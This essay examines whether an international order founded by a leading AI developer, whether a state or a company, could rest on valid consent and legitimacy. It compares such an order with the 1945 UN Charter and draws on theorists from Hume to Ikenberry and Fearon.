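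Recent American agreements have tested both readings. In October 2025 Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade deals that spared them some American tariffs. Cambodia promised not to challenge certain American tax measures at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Ding (2026) points out in *Unequal Treaties Revisited* that the United States gave almost nothing comparable in return. Ding sees a growing gap between the law, which addresses military force, and the way states use tariffs and chokepoints to apply pressure.

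Ukraine is a harder case. Early in 2025 Washington demanded a large share of its mineral wealth, then stopped military aid and intelligence while Russian troops were attacking. According to TRT World Research Centre's *Coercion and Consequences*, the threat to suspend aid brought Ukraine back to the table and led it to sign. But the United States was withdrawing help, while Russia was using the force. Just Security argues that Article 52 does not specify who must use the force, so a treaty could be void if one state obtains it by exploiting another's invasion. A leading commentary on the Convention takes the opposite view. Ukraine also had some bargaining power. President Zelenskyy refused the early drafts, and the agreement that his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, signed in April 2025 dropped the demand to repay past aid.

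An AI leader would most likely use this second kind of pressure. If Washington had offered in June 2026 to restore access to Anthropic's models for states that signed a treaty, few lawyers would have called the treaty void. A leader might also offer protection from a danger it had not created. Just Security's argument might apply if that danger were another state's invasion. But if it were an AI system that nobody controlled, no state would have used force, so Article 52 would not apply, however desperate the signatories were.

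### The same charter in two worlds

In two hypothetical worlds, 150 governments sign the same charter. It gives its founder a permanent veto, promises members a share of the benefits of AI and lets them leave on a year's notice. In the *balanced world*, the founder is a few months ahead in AI, and a state that refuses to sign pays more for AI and loses some trade but carries on. In the *dominated world*, the founder has a decisive strategic advantage. It threatens nobody, but it could impose the same rules on any state that refused.

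In the balanced world, a state comes under the rules because it signed. In the dominated world, the founder has the same power over a state whether or not it signs, so refusing would not keep the state outside the new order, though signing might get it a better place there.

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume rejected a similar claim about ordinary governments, that people consent to a ruler by staying in his country. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day cannot really leave. He compared the claim to saying that a man on a ship consents to the captain's rule by remaining aboard, although he "was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he left. The signatories of 1945 had more choice, because even those who disliked the terms could have stayed out. The people of the colonies, like the sleeping man, had no real choice,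 and in the dominated world no state would have one.

John Locke, whose theory of government Hume was attacking, used the example of a sleeping man to support the opposite conclusion. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), a man is carried asleep into a room and locked in. He wakes to find a friend he has longed to see, and gladly stays. Locke says he stays voluntarily, although he could not have left. By the same reasoning, a government in the dominated world might sign voluntarily, because it thinks the charter excellent and would have signed in the balanced world too. Article 52 follows the same logic, since it does not void a treaty if force played no part in producing it.

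Locke's example of a man who gladly stays in a locked room is a good reply to the claim that nobody in the dominated world could sign willingly. But the man's contentment does not give the person with the key a right to keep the room locked, or justify keeping him there if he wants to leave an hour later. Likewise, a government's willing signature in the dominated world is evidence that the charter was attractive when the government signed it, and perhaps a reason for the government to keep its word. It is still a poor basis for a permanent right to rule, because the government never had the power to refuse that rule.

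If a government cannot stay out of the order, one of the conditions of consent fails whether or not the government knows this, even if the founder makes no threat. A government that wrongly believes it could stay out lacks the most important fact about the agreement. One that knows it cannot has no reason to think that its answer matters, and Hume thought that a person consents by staying in a country only if he "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice".

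Such a founder could try to make refusal safe. American rules on medical research in prisons address a smaller version of this problem, since a prisoner may fear that refusing to take part will delay his release. Since 1978 the rules have allowed only a few kinds of study and required an assurance that parole boards will ignore whether a prisoner took part. The assurance is believable because the researchers do not run the parole board and courts have authority over both. An all-powerful founder could sincerely promise to leave refusing states alone, but nobody could enforce the promise.

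A founder with decisive capability could still obtain valid consent to particular things. If it offered a vaccine or a power station to a hundred countries, and thirty refused and suffered nothing for it, the acceptance of the other seventy would count as consent. It could not obtain valid consent to its own supremacy in the same way, because no state could decline it. The founder would have to ask before it became supreme, while other states could still say no, or else give up enough power to make a refusal effective. Forethought suggests that a founder could give up power by handing the model weights to political leaders. After that, other states might be able to consent to what came next.

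### Legitimacy without consent

Hume thought consent the best foundation for a government where it existed, but he found that almost every government had begun in conquest or usurpation. He still thought people had a duty to obey such governments, because society could not survive without government. In his view, promises bind us for the same kind of reason, so he saw no point in deriving the duty to obey from an imaginary promise.

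An AI leader could borrow this argument, but it would help less than the leader might hope. Hume was defending settled governments, partly because overthrowing them brings disorder. Most people already have a government, so a new ruler of the world would have to show that people need something existing states cannot provide. Protection from dangerous AI might qualify, but it would justify only as much power as that protection requires.

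Buchanan and Keohane offer a more modern version, written for bodies such as the WTO and the Security Council. They define legitimacy as the right to rule, which an institution can have or lack regardless of what people believe about it. They argue that state consent cannot be the test, for several reasons. Many governments abuse their own people and have no legitimacy to pass on. If every state had to consent, any tyranny could block a valuable institution. Even for weak democracies, joining the WTO is "hardly voluntary", because staying out would hurt them badly.

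They also argue that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting alone than from the same states inside an institution. This fairly describes the choice at San Francisco, and it would be an even stronger reason to sign in the dominated world. But it explains only why signing is prudent, and paying a gang can be prudent without making the gang's power legitimate.

They keep a limited role for consent. An institution without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights is presumably illegitimate, though a few such states may stay out. It should also meet three substantive conditions:

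- *Minimal moral acceptability*: it does not persist in violating the most basic human rights.
- *Comparative benefit*: it provides benefits that people could not get otherwise, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- *Integrity*: its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and stated goals.

An institution can fall short on one of these conditions and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. Since outsiders often cannot check the conditions, Buchanan and Keohane also require openness. An institution must give outsiders usable information, justify its major decisions publicly and let people contest the standards used to judge it. Persistent secrecy is itself a reason to presume that an institution is illegitimate. The UN does not easily meet these standards. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that the Security Council's legitimacy suffers if its decision process prevents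 it from stopping mass atrocities, and the veto has done this more than once.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives consent a more central place. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, he seeks to realise democratic principles in world politics while accepting that states remain its main actors. He favours a fair association of democratic states over a world democracy, which, as Álvarez (2016) explains, would be appropriate only if everyone had a roughly equal stake in its decisions. For Christiano, fair bargaining matters as well as consent. In the abstract of a lecture in Simon Fraser University's *President's Dream Colloquium on Justice Beyond National Boundaries*, he says he will examine how taking unfair advantage of a state to secure its consent can reduce the legitimacy of the resulting institution. A leader who behaved like the water seller would fail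 this test of fairness without coercing anyone.

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, replies that an institution can have some legitimacy because of the good it does, even if it is undemocratic and nobody agreed to it under fair conditions. He also thinks people in different countries do not yet depend on one another enough for justice to require a common legal order that removes much of their states' sovereignty. Superintelligence could change that. If one training run could endanger everyone, people's stakes in decisions about it would be much closer to equal, and the usual arguments against giving everyone a vote would be weaker.

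### Whether an AI-led order could qualify

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions that do not try to monopolise force and whose major actions need the consent of states. An order that several AI powers founded by treaty, such as Forethought's Intelsat-like body, might fit this description in its early years. A project that had become a de facto world government would not fit it, and would need to meet the higher standard that people apply to states, which most people now expect to be democratic.

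Even on the lower standard, a dominant leader could distort the test of comparative benefit. Forethought expects that the first project to reach superintelligence might be able to use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building it. The leader's order would then pass the test because the leader had removed every feasible alternative. The order should therefore be compared with what other states could have built if the leader had let them.

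An AI-led order could easily promise to respect basic rights, and it might do so. Integrity would take years to establish. Openness would be the hardest condition to meet, since the leader would have good reasons to keep model weights and dangerous capabilities secret. Inspectors from other countries could see some of this material in confidence, but only the leader's staff, or its AI, would fully understand the systems they were inspecting. Even justified secrecy might leave other states with no way of knowing whether the leader met the other conditions.

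Forethought accepts that most of the world would have no vote in its preferred order, a coalition of democracies. It prefers this to a global democracy because it thinks the United States would never give up so much power and the gain from including everyone would be small. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. It also argues that most of those affected would be future people, animals or digital minds, which neither arrangement represents.

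The multiplication is a reasonable rough measure of how many moral outlooks an order takes into account, but a bad measure of who has a grievance. Seven billion people without a vote do not have a smaller grievance because a few hundred million others can vote. If the multiplication did measure grievances, excluding the 750 million colonial subjects of 1945 would hardly have mattered, since including them would have increased the number of represented people by less than half.

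Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join its project, 31 per cent agreed. The difference is a reason for caution about a global vote. But 31 per cent is still a sizeable minority, and the coalition would be guarding a far more dangerous kind of power than any government has held.

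The plan's best remedy for the missing consent is its expiry date, after which the members would have to agree on new terms. This would meet Buchanan and Keohane's demand that people be able to revise the terms. The Charter's history gives some reason to doubt that the renegotiation would take place, because governments have still not held the review conference they agreed to in 1955. Until the expiry date, governments that want the renegotiation would need to keep something the leader cannot do without, such as a share of the chips or joint control of the model weights.

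## Governments and companies as founders

Consent between states requires governments on both sides, but an AI leader might be a company. In 1945 a government that signed the Charter could pass laws to carry it out, raise taxes to pay its dues and send troops. It had public authority, a recognised power to make and enforce rules for a population. Some founders were also accountable, because a legislature could reject what they had signed or voters could remove them. An order founded by a company might lack both public authority and this kind of accountability.

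### Which founders of 1945 were accountable

Only two of the five permanent members had to put the Charter to an elected legislature. In the United States, the Senate had to approve it. In Britain, Clement Attlee, who had gone to San Francisco as Churchill's deputy, became prime minister after the July election, and the new House of Commons approved the Charter in August. In France, de Gaulle's provisional government ratified it seven weeks before voters elected an assembly. China was a one-party state, although its delegation included a Communist. Several smaller founders, including Canada and Australia, also put the Charter to their parliaments.

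The Soviet Union had public authority without accountability. In its first national election after the UN's founding, in February 1946, voters had one candidate for each seat. The other founders accepted its signature anyway, because the Soviet government controlled the territory and army that its promises concerned. Those promises outlasted the people who made them, because Russia still has the Soviet seat and its duties. The founding therefore supports the claim that a founder must be able to commit a country, but not the stronger claim that a founder must be democratic.

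### The American ratification

American presidents knew from Woodrow Wilson's experience what happened when they ignored the legislature. Wilson asked voters for a mandate for the League of Nations in the 1918 congressional elections, and his party lost both chambers. In March 1920 the treaty containing the League's covenant fell seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed in the Senate.

Roosevelt's early approach to the Republicans had worked by November 1943, when both chambers of Congress had passed resolutions in favour of an international organisation. At San Francisco, the Senate affected the negotiations before it had a text to vote on. Vandenberg and Dulles were especially active on Latin America because they believed the Senate would insist on keeping traditional American influence there, according to Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter*.

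Private groups added to the State Department's publicity campaign. The Woodrow Wilson Foundation posted 318,000 free copies of the Dumbarton Oaks text and nearly went bankrupt. Another group released a million copies of a cartoon brochure called *From the Garden of Eden to Dumbarton Oaks*. On the eve of the conference, 94 per cent of Americans had heard of it, according to polls that van der Merwe and Hadshar cite. But the government also steered the debate by choosing which campaigning groups could attend the conference, and it left out both supporters of world government and isolationists.

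There were still isolationists in the Senate when Truman presented the Charter there in person on 2 July, six days after the signing (Truman Library, 1945). The Senate voted on 28 July, and the Congressional Record (1945) confirms the usual count of 89 to 2, when 61 votes would have been enough. Colleagues of the five absent senators announced that four would have voted yes and one, Hiram Johnson of California, would have voted no, so a full Senate would have divided 93 to 3. The majority consisted of 53 Democrats, 35 Republicans and one Progressive, according to the Southland Times' *Charter Ratified by U.S. Senate* (1945).

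Two senators voted against the Charter, the Republicans William Langer of North Dakota and Henrik Shipstead of Minnesota. Langer said that he had promised his voters never to send their sons to fight in Europe, and that he could not support a body with authority to do so. He also complained that the Senate was voting without having asked the 11 million Americans who were away in uniform. He quoted Senator Styles Bridges, who had said that the framers of the US Constitution would never have let a few states veto the rest, though Bridges voted for the Charter. Voters could judge all the senators afterwards, and in 1946 North Dakota re-elected Langer, while Minnesota's Republicans did not renominate Shipstead.

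Senators also wanted to know who would approve any later agreement to supply American troops to the Security Council. Truman answered from the Potsdam conference that he would ask Congress to approve such agreements by legislation. Senator Scott Lucas said this meant the president could not make them alone. Congress wrote the promise into a separate act on American participation in the UN, which the Senate passed in December by 65 votes to 7, according to *This Day In History*.

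### What a company would sign with

If a company built AGI first and offered other countries its own charter, its chief executive would presumably sign it. That signature would commit much less than Truman's, or even Stalin's, because a company has employees, shareholders and customers but no citizens. The company could promise how its own systems would behave, but not that any population would obey a common rule or admit inspectors.

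The public would not have chosen the people who signed. North Dakotans could ask Langer whether he had kept his word, but a company's directors have made no pledge to voters and owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. Some firms have tried to change this, including Anthropic, which set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The trust guards against the profit motive, but the public cannot remove the trustees either.

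A company also has no courts of its own. It can set up an appeals panel, as Meta did for decisions about users' posts, but other countries would have to trust the company to keep obeying the panel. Courts belong to states, and a company answers to those courts only while they can enforce their rulings. The International Court of Justice could not hear a case against the company, because its Statute allows only states to be parties.

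A company also cannot make treaties in its own right. In 1952 the International Court of Justice ruled that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was a contract, not a treaty, although they had agreed on it after Britain took their dispute to the League of Nations. Iran had nationalised its oil industry the year before. Governments that joined a company's order might find it just as easy to leave, at least if the company had no power to stop them.

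Companies have held governing powers when a state lent them. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025) thinks that the most important divide over AI may be between the public and private sectors, because AI is moving economic and, increasingly, political power away from governments. He compares today's technology firms with the East India Company, which had its own army, though he accepts that the firms may be less powerful. The company also ran courts and made treaties with Indian rulers, under rights granted by the English crown. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it kept collecting them through the famine that devastated the province five years later.

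Forethought argues that corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for political power. By default, an AGI built by a company would obey either the chief executive or the board. The chief executive might outwit, collude with or ignore the board, and even a board that kept control would be acting for a few large shareholders.

The closest thing to a test of whether an AI company's leader can be removed came at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The directors had the formal right to remove him but could not enforce their decision. One episode at one company is weak evidence, and the staff may have been right about Altman. Still, Churchill resigned on the day he lost the 1945 election, and no threat from his supporters could have kept him in office.

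### What companies have promised so far

In 2026 the heads of AI companies took a visible part in talks about international rules. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

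The essay is not binding, and either company could withdraw its promise about evaluators. Coordinating the pace would be even harder because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. The companies would probably need the government's permission to slow down together.

On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the UN Security Council. Altman said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious incidents. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said protecting the public could not be left to technology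 companies, while the United States opposed a global regulator, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported. The executives could not vote or propose a resolution, and the briefing imposed no duties on them or the Council.

A former chief of staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, criticised the choice of speakers in IPS Journal. The only briefer from outside the industry was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Apart from member states' representatives, no women spoke, and nobody from the Global South or civil society did. The Council could have invited the panel's other co-chair, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. The complaint is fair, and the organisers of 1945 were selective too. But the groups that the State Department kept away from San Francisco could still lobby the senators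 who would vote on the UN Charter, whereas the briefing produced nothing for a legislature to vote on.

Six days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's firm, which some reports call xAI and others SpaceX. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent outside evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clauses, including an acknowledgement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

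Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). A constitution normally lets someone other than the rulers enforce it against them. The Accord contains no penalties, and the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety" (MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026)). The Accord also does not name a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). The companies' promises could still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken promises to consumers as deceptive.

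The signatories met officials again on 3 December and accepted some deadlines. By the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The companies made a weaker commitment on board review. They "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make a failure easier to see, but the published accounts mention no penalty for missing one.

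| Event or text | Who took part | What it obliges them to do | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, 1945 | Governments, after ratification | Carry out Security Council decisions, pay dues | Possible sanctions, expulsion or loss of the Assembly vote, though a permanent member can veto the first two |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 12 September 2026 | Amodei, with support from Altman and Musk | Nothing, apart from two companies' own promises on evaluators | Damage to reputation |
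| Security Council briefing, 23 September 2026 | Three executives and Bengio, as speakers | Nothing | Nothing |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies | Nothing by law, though the companies promised controls and audits | Damage to reputation, perhaps a consumer-protection case |

### If the government steps in

Forethought answers that the home government would take control before a company could found anything. The United States did something similar in 1946, when Congress put the whole field of atomic energy under a public commission and the firms that had run the wartime plants kept only contracts. The order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 also shows that Washington can direct an AI company within hours.

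Stopping a company is easier than running it, however, and a government can act too late. Parliament tightened its supervision of the East India Company in stages but did not take over until 1858, after a large rebellion in northern India and 93 years after the Company took charge of Bengal's taxes. A government might have only months to act against an AI company. The reply also assumes that the government can see what the company is doing. Under the Accord, the auditors and internal teams report to the company's board, although Trump told the General Assembly that the Justice Department would watch AI closely.

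American law could also slow a takeover. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress, and he gave them back. The same rule might protect a laboratory, at least until Congress acted. It would also give the public's representatives a say in who controlled AGI.

A successful government takeover would give the founder public authority but leave one state in charge. Forethought expects a project taken over this way to be hasty and to exclude other countries. The home government's superior force restrains a company but not the government itself.

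Americans would then have whatever protection their own institutions gave them. If the president founded an order by treaty, he would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, as in 1945. He might instead use an executive agreement, which needs no vote, or announce terms that other countries could accept or reject. Senators saw the danger of being bypassed in 1945 and made Truman say in advance how he would proceed. Foreigners would have to rely on their own governments' bargaining power. A Kenyan cannot vote for an American president or for the chief executive of an American company, though Kenya can at least make a treaty with the United States.

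## Expected changes in power as a reason to share it

A founder that no voter can remove might still limit its own power if it expected to be weaker later, because rules written while it is strong could protect it after its strength has gone. The political scientist John Ikenberry built a theory of postwar settlements on this idea, which offers one of the few reasons to expect a leader to share power when nobody can force it to.

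### Why a winner might limit itself

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. Each war left one state with a "windfall" of power, which it could use to dominate the others, or it could abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that they would support. Weaker states feared both domination and abandonment, so the leader had to reassure them by joining institutions that also limited its own actions. It gave up some immediate gains in return for rules that would benefit it for longer. Jervis, Nau and Schweller, in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange of letters about the book, quote its central claim that the leader is "sitting on a declining power base".

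The only baker in a town can charge high prices. If she hears that a competitor will open in two years, she may offer her customers five-year contracts at a moderate price. They sign because their bread gets cheaper right away, and she keeps them as customers after the competitor arrives.

The argument needs four premises:

- The leader expects its lead to shrink.
- Rules outlast the power that produced them, because replacing an institution is harder than keeping it.
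- Weaker states cooperate more willingly if the leader accepts limits too.
- The leader can make those limits believable.

Ikenberry thinks the 1945 settlement among the industrial democracies fits his argument best, partly because the gap in power was very large, so the United States had more to offer and the others had more to fear. The main members were also democracies, whose promises are easier to believe because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can lobby them.

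### What the United States expected in 1945

American leaders had good reason to expect their country's lead to shrink. The United States dominated world manufacturing partly because the war had wrecked its competitors' factories, and those competitors would rebuild. It paid for some of the rebuilding itself, giving western Europe about 13 billion dollars in Marshall Plan aid from 1948. That year George Kennan, the State Department's head of planning, wrote that Americans had about half the world's wealth and 6.3 per cent of its people. He thought their task was to "maintain this position of disparity".

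It is harder to show that this expectation shaped the Charter. Planning began before the United States had its wartime lead, and officials mostly recorded that they wanted to avoid repeating the League's failure and to satisfy the Senate. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *The Rules-Based International Order*, arguing that the US government did not set out in the 1940s to build a liberal order at all. In his view, peace came from an eventual understanding with the Soviet Union, based on respect for its power and interests. His objection is stronger against claims about NATO and the postwar monetary system, which he studies in detail, than against claims about the Charter. Officials did plan the Charter years ahead, but that does not show they were preparing for American decline.

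Britain fits the theory better. Its officials had known for years that the war was using up the country's wealth, and in August 1945 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned the cabinet that the country faced "a financial Dunkirk". By then Britain had secured a permanent seat for itself and helped France get one. The state with the most reason to insure against decline was therefore one of the leader's partners.

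### What the limits cost

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, think that the institutions Ikenberry describes did little to limit the United States. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubted that institutions could restrain a dominant state, arguing that they are either tools of strong states, and so bind only the weak, or independent of them, and so cannot bind the strong. Glaser (2019) claims more narrowly that a powerful state cannot effectively limit its own use of force when the stakes are high enough. Ikenberry himself says that the United States tried to lock other states in while keeping itself as free as possible.

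The Charter supports the realists, because the veto exempted the United States from the Security Council's most important decisions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that Washington had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after failing to win the Council's approval. Ikenberry later discussed the Iraq War in *Reflections on After victory* (2019), which reassesses his argument.

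The United States accepted firmer limits in trade. In November 2003 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against its tariffs on steel, and President George W. Bush withdrew them the next month. The ruling worked partly because the European Union had threatened to retaliate with duties on more than two billion dollars of American exports. The United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear an appeal.

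Robert Jervis agreed that an institution will not stop a major power at the moment of decision, and he found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry about the United States. But he thought institutions could change what a state wanted, and what it was able to do, long before that moment. Germany has no nuclear weapons, for example, partly because NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. Likewise, an institution that kept an AI leader from building an automated army would restrain it better than a rule against using one. The other mechanisms Jervis described, such as habit and growing domestic support, took decades to work in NATO and might have only months with AI.

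Glaser also objects that Ikenberry's theory mostly covers relations among an order's own members. NATO reassured the West Germans about American power, but the binding argument hardly applies to the Soviet Union, which was outside NATO. Similarly, a group of democracies that developed AI together might reassure one another without giving China any reason to trust them.

### Power moved and the permanent seats did not

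The UN had 51 members in 1945, 99 by the end of 1960, and 193 after South Sudan joined in 2011. It had four African members at its founding and has 54 now. Power also shifted among the large economies. The table gives Maddison's estimates of shares of world output, and its second row covers the same territory throughout.

| State | Permanent seat | 1950 | 1973 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes | 27% | 22% | 19% |
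| Soviet Union and its successors | yes (now Russia) | 10% | 9% | 4% |
| Britain | yes | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| France | yes | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| China | yes | 5% | 5% | 17% |
| Japan | no | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| Germany, East and West | no | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| India | no | 4% | 3% | 7% |

By 1973 Japan and Germany each had a larger economy than Britain or France, and India has since overtaken Britain and France as well. None of the three has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. In 2005 they and Brazil proposed adding six permanent seats, but never put the proposal to a vote.

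New members did win more elected seats. When the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council in 1963, France and the Soviet Union voted against and the United States and Britain abstained. But all four ratified the change within two years, since none wanted to be the only one to offend the new states. Membership has still grown faster than the Council. In 1945 there was one elected seat for about every eight members without a permanent seat, and now there is one for about every nineteen.

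The veto protected the United States against a later loss of influence at the UN, whether or not anyone had intended it to. The United States did not need it until decolonisation changed the majority there. In 1971 the General Assembly voted 76 to 35 to give China's seat to the government in Beijing, against American wishes. Since 1970 the United States has used the veto more than any other permanent member.

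The history supports Ikenberry's premise that rules outlast power. But the rule that lasted was a privilege rather than a limit the leader placed on itself. A state that fears decline may therefore respond by entrenching its own position, which protects only that state.

### If the lead grows

An AI leader would have less reason to share power now if it expected its lead to compound because its systems speed up its own research. Any rule it accepted today would restrict it more later, when it would need other states' cooperation less.

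Ikenberry's theory is misleading here unless one considers whether a lead is growing or shrinking as well as how large it is. He argues that a larger gap in power makes institutions more likely, and the gap between an AI leader and everyone else could be larger than any in 1945. But the leader in his theory is past its peak, while one that expects the gap to keep widening has a reason to delay sharing power.

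A growing lead also changes which side wants a treaty sooner. Ikenberry notes that weaker states in 1945 might have done better to wait until the leader had declined and then ask for better terms. Weaker states facing an AI leader would expect worse terms every month, so they would want a treaty at once.

An AI leader can't be sure that its lead will compound, though. Rivals could steal its models, research could hit a bottleneck, or a country with more electricity and factories could overtake it. The individuals in charge may also expect to lose power even if their country does not, since a president leaves office and may be succeeded by an opponent. Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) found that constitutional drafters in Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia gave courts more power where no party could count on winning elections, as insurance against losing them. An American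 government that expected to lose the next election would have a similar reason to limit what any president can do with AI.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even a leader that wanted to share power might be unable to convince anyone that it would. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines this problem. War destroys things, so two states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may still fail when the balance of power is changing. The rising state can promise to be moderate later, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger, so the declining state may attack while it still has a chance.

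Suppose two states, a leader in AI and its rival, are competing for something worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 10. The rival would have a 40 per cent chance of winning today but only 5 per cent in a year, because the leader's AI is improving.

- If they fight today, the rival expects 30 (40 minus 10) and the leader expects 50 (60 minus 10).
- Both would do better by agreeing that the rival gets 35 and the leader 65.
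- In a year the leader could expect 85 from a fight (95 minus 10), so it would no longer settle for 65.
- The most that the rival could then hold out for is 15, so it does better to fight today.

Peace fails because the rival's chance falls by 35 points, more than the 20 points the two sides together save by not fighting. If its chance fell only to 25 per cent, it could still hold out for 35 in a year and would have no reason to attack. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows more generally that shifts in power can lead to war when they are large and fast compared with the cost of fighting. An intelligence explosion would be such a shift.

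Nuclear weapons reduce the incentive to fight because they make war far more destructive. If each side would lose 40 by fighting, the rival would have no reason to fight today. Sabotaging a data centre would lead to much smaller losses than a nuclear war, so a rival that mistrusts the leader's promises is more likely to try sabotage.

The leader could avoid the need for trust by handing over something it cannot take back. It could give other governments a copy of the model weights or ship them chips before its lead becomes overwhelming. But this would shrink its lead and put dangerous models in more hands.

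### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Rivals may find it easier to agree to share power before they know which of them will win it. The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", as if nobody knew their place in society. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what to do before AI research speeds up, applies the idea to the United States and China. Each could promise that if it wins the race to superintelligence, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. The paper suggests that a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything.

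This is true if each additional share matters less than the one before, as with money for most people. A common model sets the value of a share equal to its square root.

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A certain 20% | √0.2 | 0.447 |
| A 20% chance of everything, otherwise nothing | 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √0 | 0.2 |

The certain 20 per cent share is worth more than twice as much as the gamble. But a chance *p* of everything is worth *p*, so a rival that puts its own chance of winning above about 45 per cent would turn the share down.

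That rival might still accept a larger share. The smallest certain share worth as much as a chance *p* of winning everything is *p*². A state with an 80 per cent chance would accept any share above 64 per cent, and its opponent, with a 20 per cent chance, would accept any share above 4 per cent. Together they need 68 per cent, leaving 32 per cent to bargain over. Agreement is impossible only if both are too confident. If each puts its own chance at 80 per cent, each wants at least 64 per cent, and no division can satisfy both.

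Attitudes to risk matter as much as confidence. Economists measure caution with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0.5 for the square-root rule. According to the paper, the index is usually above 1 for people, and US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4. With an index of 1.4, if the loser of the race keeps 1 per cent instead of nothing, a rival would take the certain 20 per cent unless it thought its chance of winning was above about 83 per cent.

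A leader may be much less averse to risking power than an ordinary person is to risking money. Someone who wants to remake the world according to an ideology may value each additional share of power as much as the last, and so see a certain 20 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of everything as equally good. Someone who wants supremacy for its own sake gets almost nothing from 20 per cent and would rather gamble. The estimates of risk aversion used in cost-benefit analysis are therefore weak evidence about how Xi or Trump would choose.

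The veil argument also needs a way to enforce the agreement. The paper accepts that the winner would have no incentive to share once superintelligence exists, which is the same problem Fearon describes. It calls making such promises credible "very challenging" and expresses hope that AI could help. For example, if inspectors could verify that a model follows published rules, other countries would know how it would treat them. Nobody can yet do this reliably, so for now ignorance about who will win explains why rivals might want a binding agreement, but not how they could get one.

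### Interim rules and who ends them

A leader that will not give up power permanently might agree to share it for a few years, and weaker states might accept a poor arrangement if they knew when it would end. Forethought recommends an explicitly temporary order for a different reason. Nobody knows how to design a good world government, and people would probably design a better one after more thought, with help from advanced AI. Forethought's plan borrows the idea of a temporary order from Intelsat, which began under an interim agreement.

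Forethought also wants each country's voting weight to be fixed. Advanced AI might make it possible to create new people quickly, including digital ones, so a country could seize control under one-person-one-vote by multiplying its population. But Forethought admits that fixed weights could become very disproportionate over time, as the permanent seats of 1945 did. Fixing the weights therefore makes an end date more important.

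The Charter shows one way a temporary rule can become permanent. Under Article 106, the five powers were to consult one another on joint action to keep the peace until enough agreements to supply the Security Council with troops took effect. Those agreements were never made, so the rule has never ended. Forethought's plan partly avoids this problem because it expires by 2045 at the latest. But the leader could delay an earlier expiry by denying that it had reached AGI, and by 2045 its advantage might be too great to challenge.

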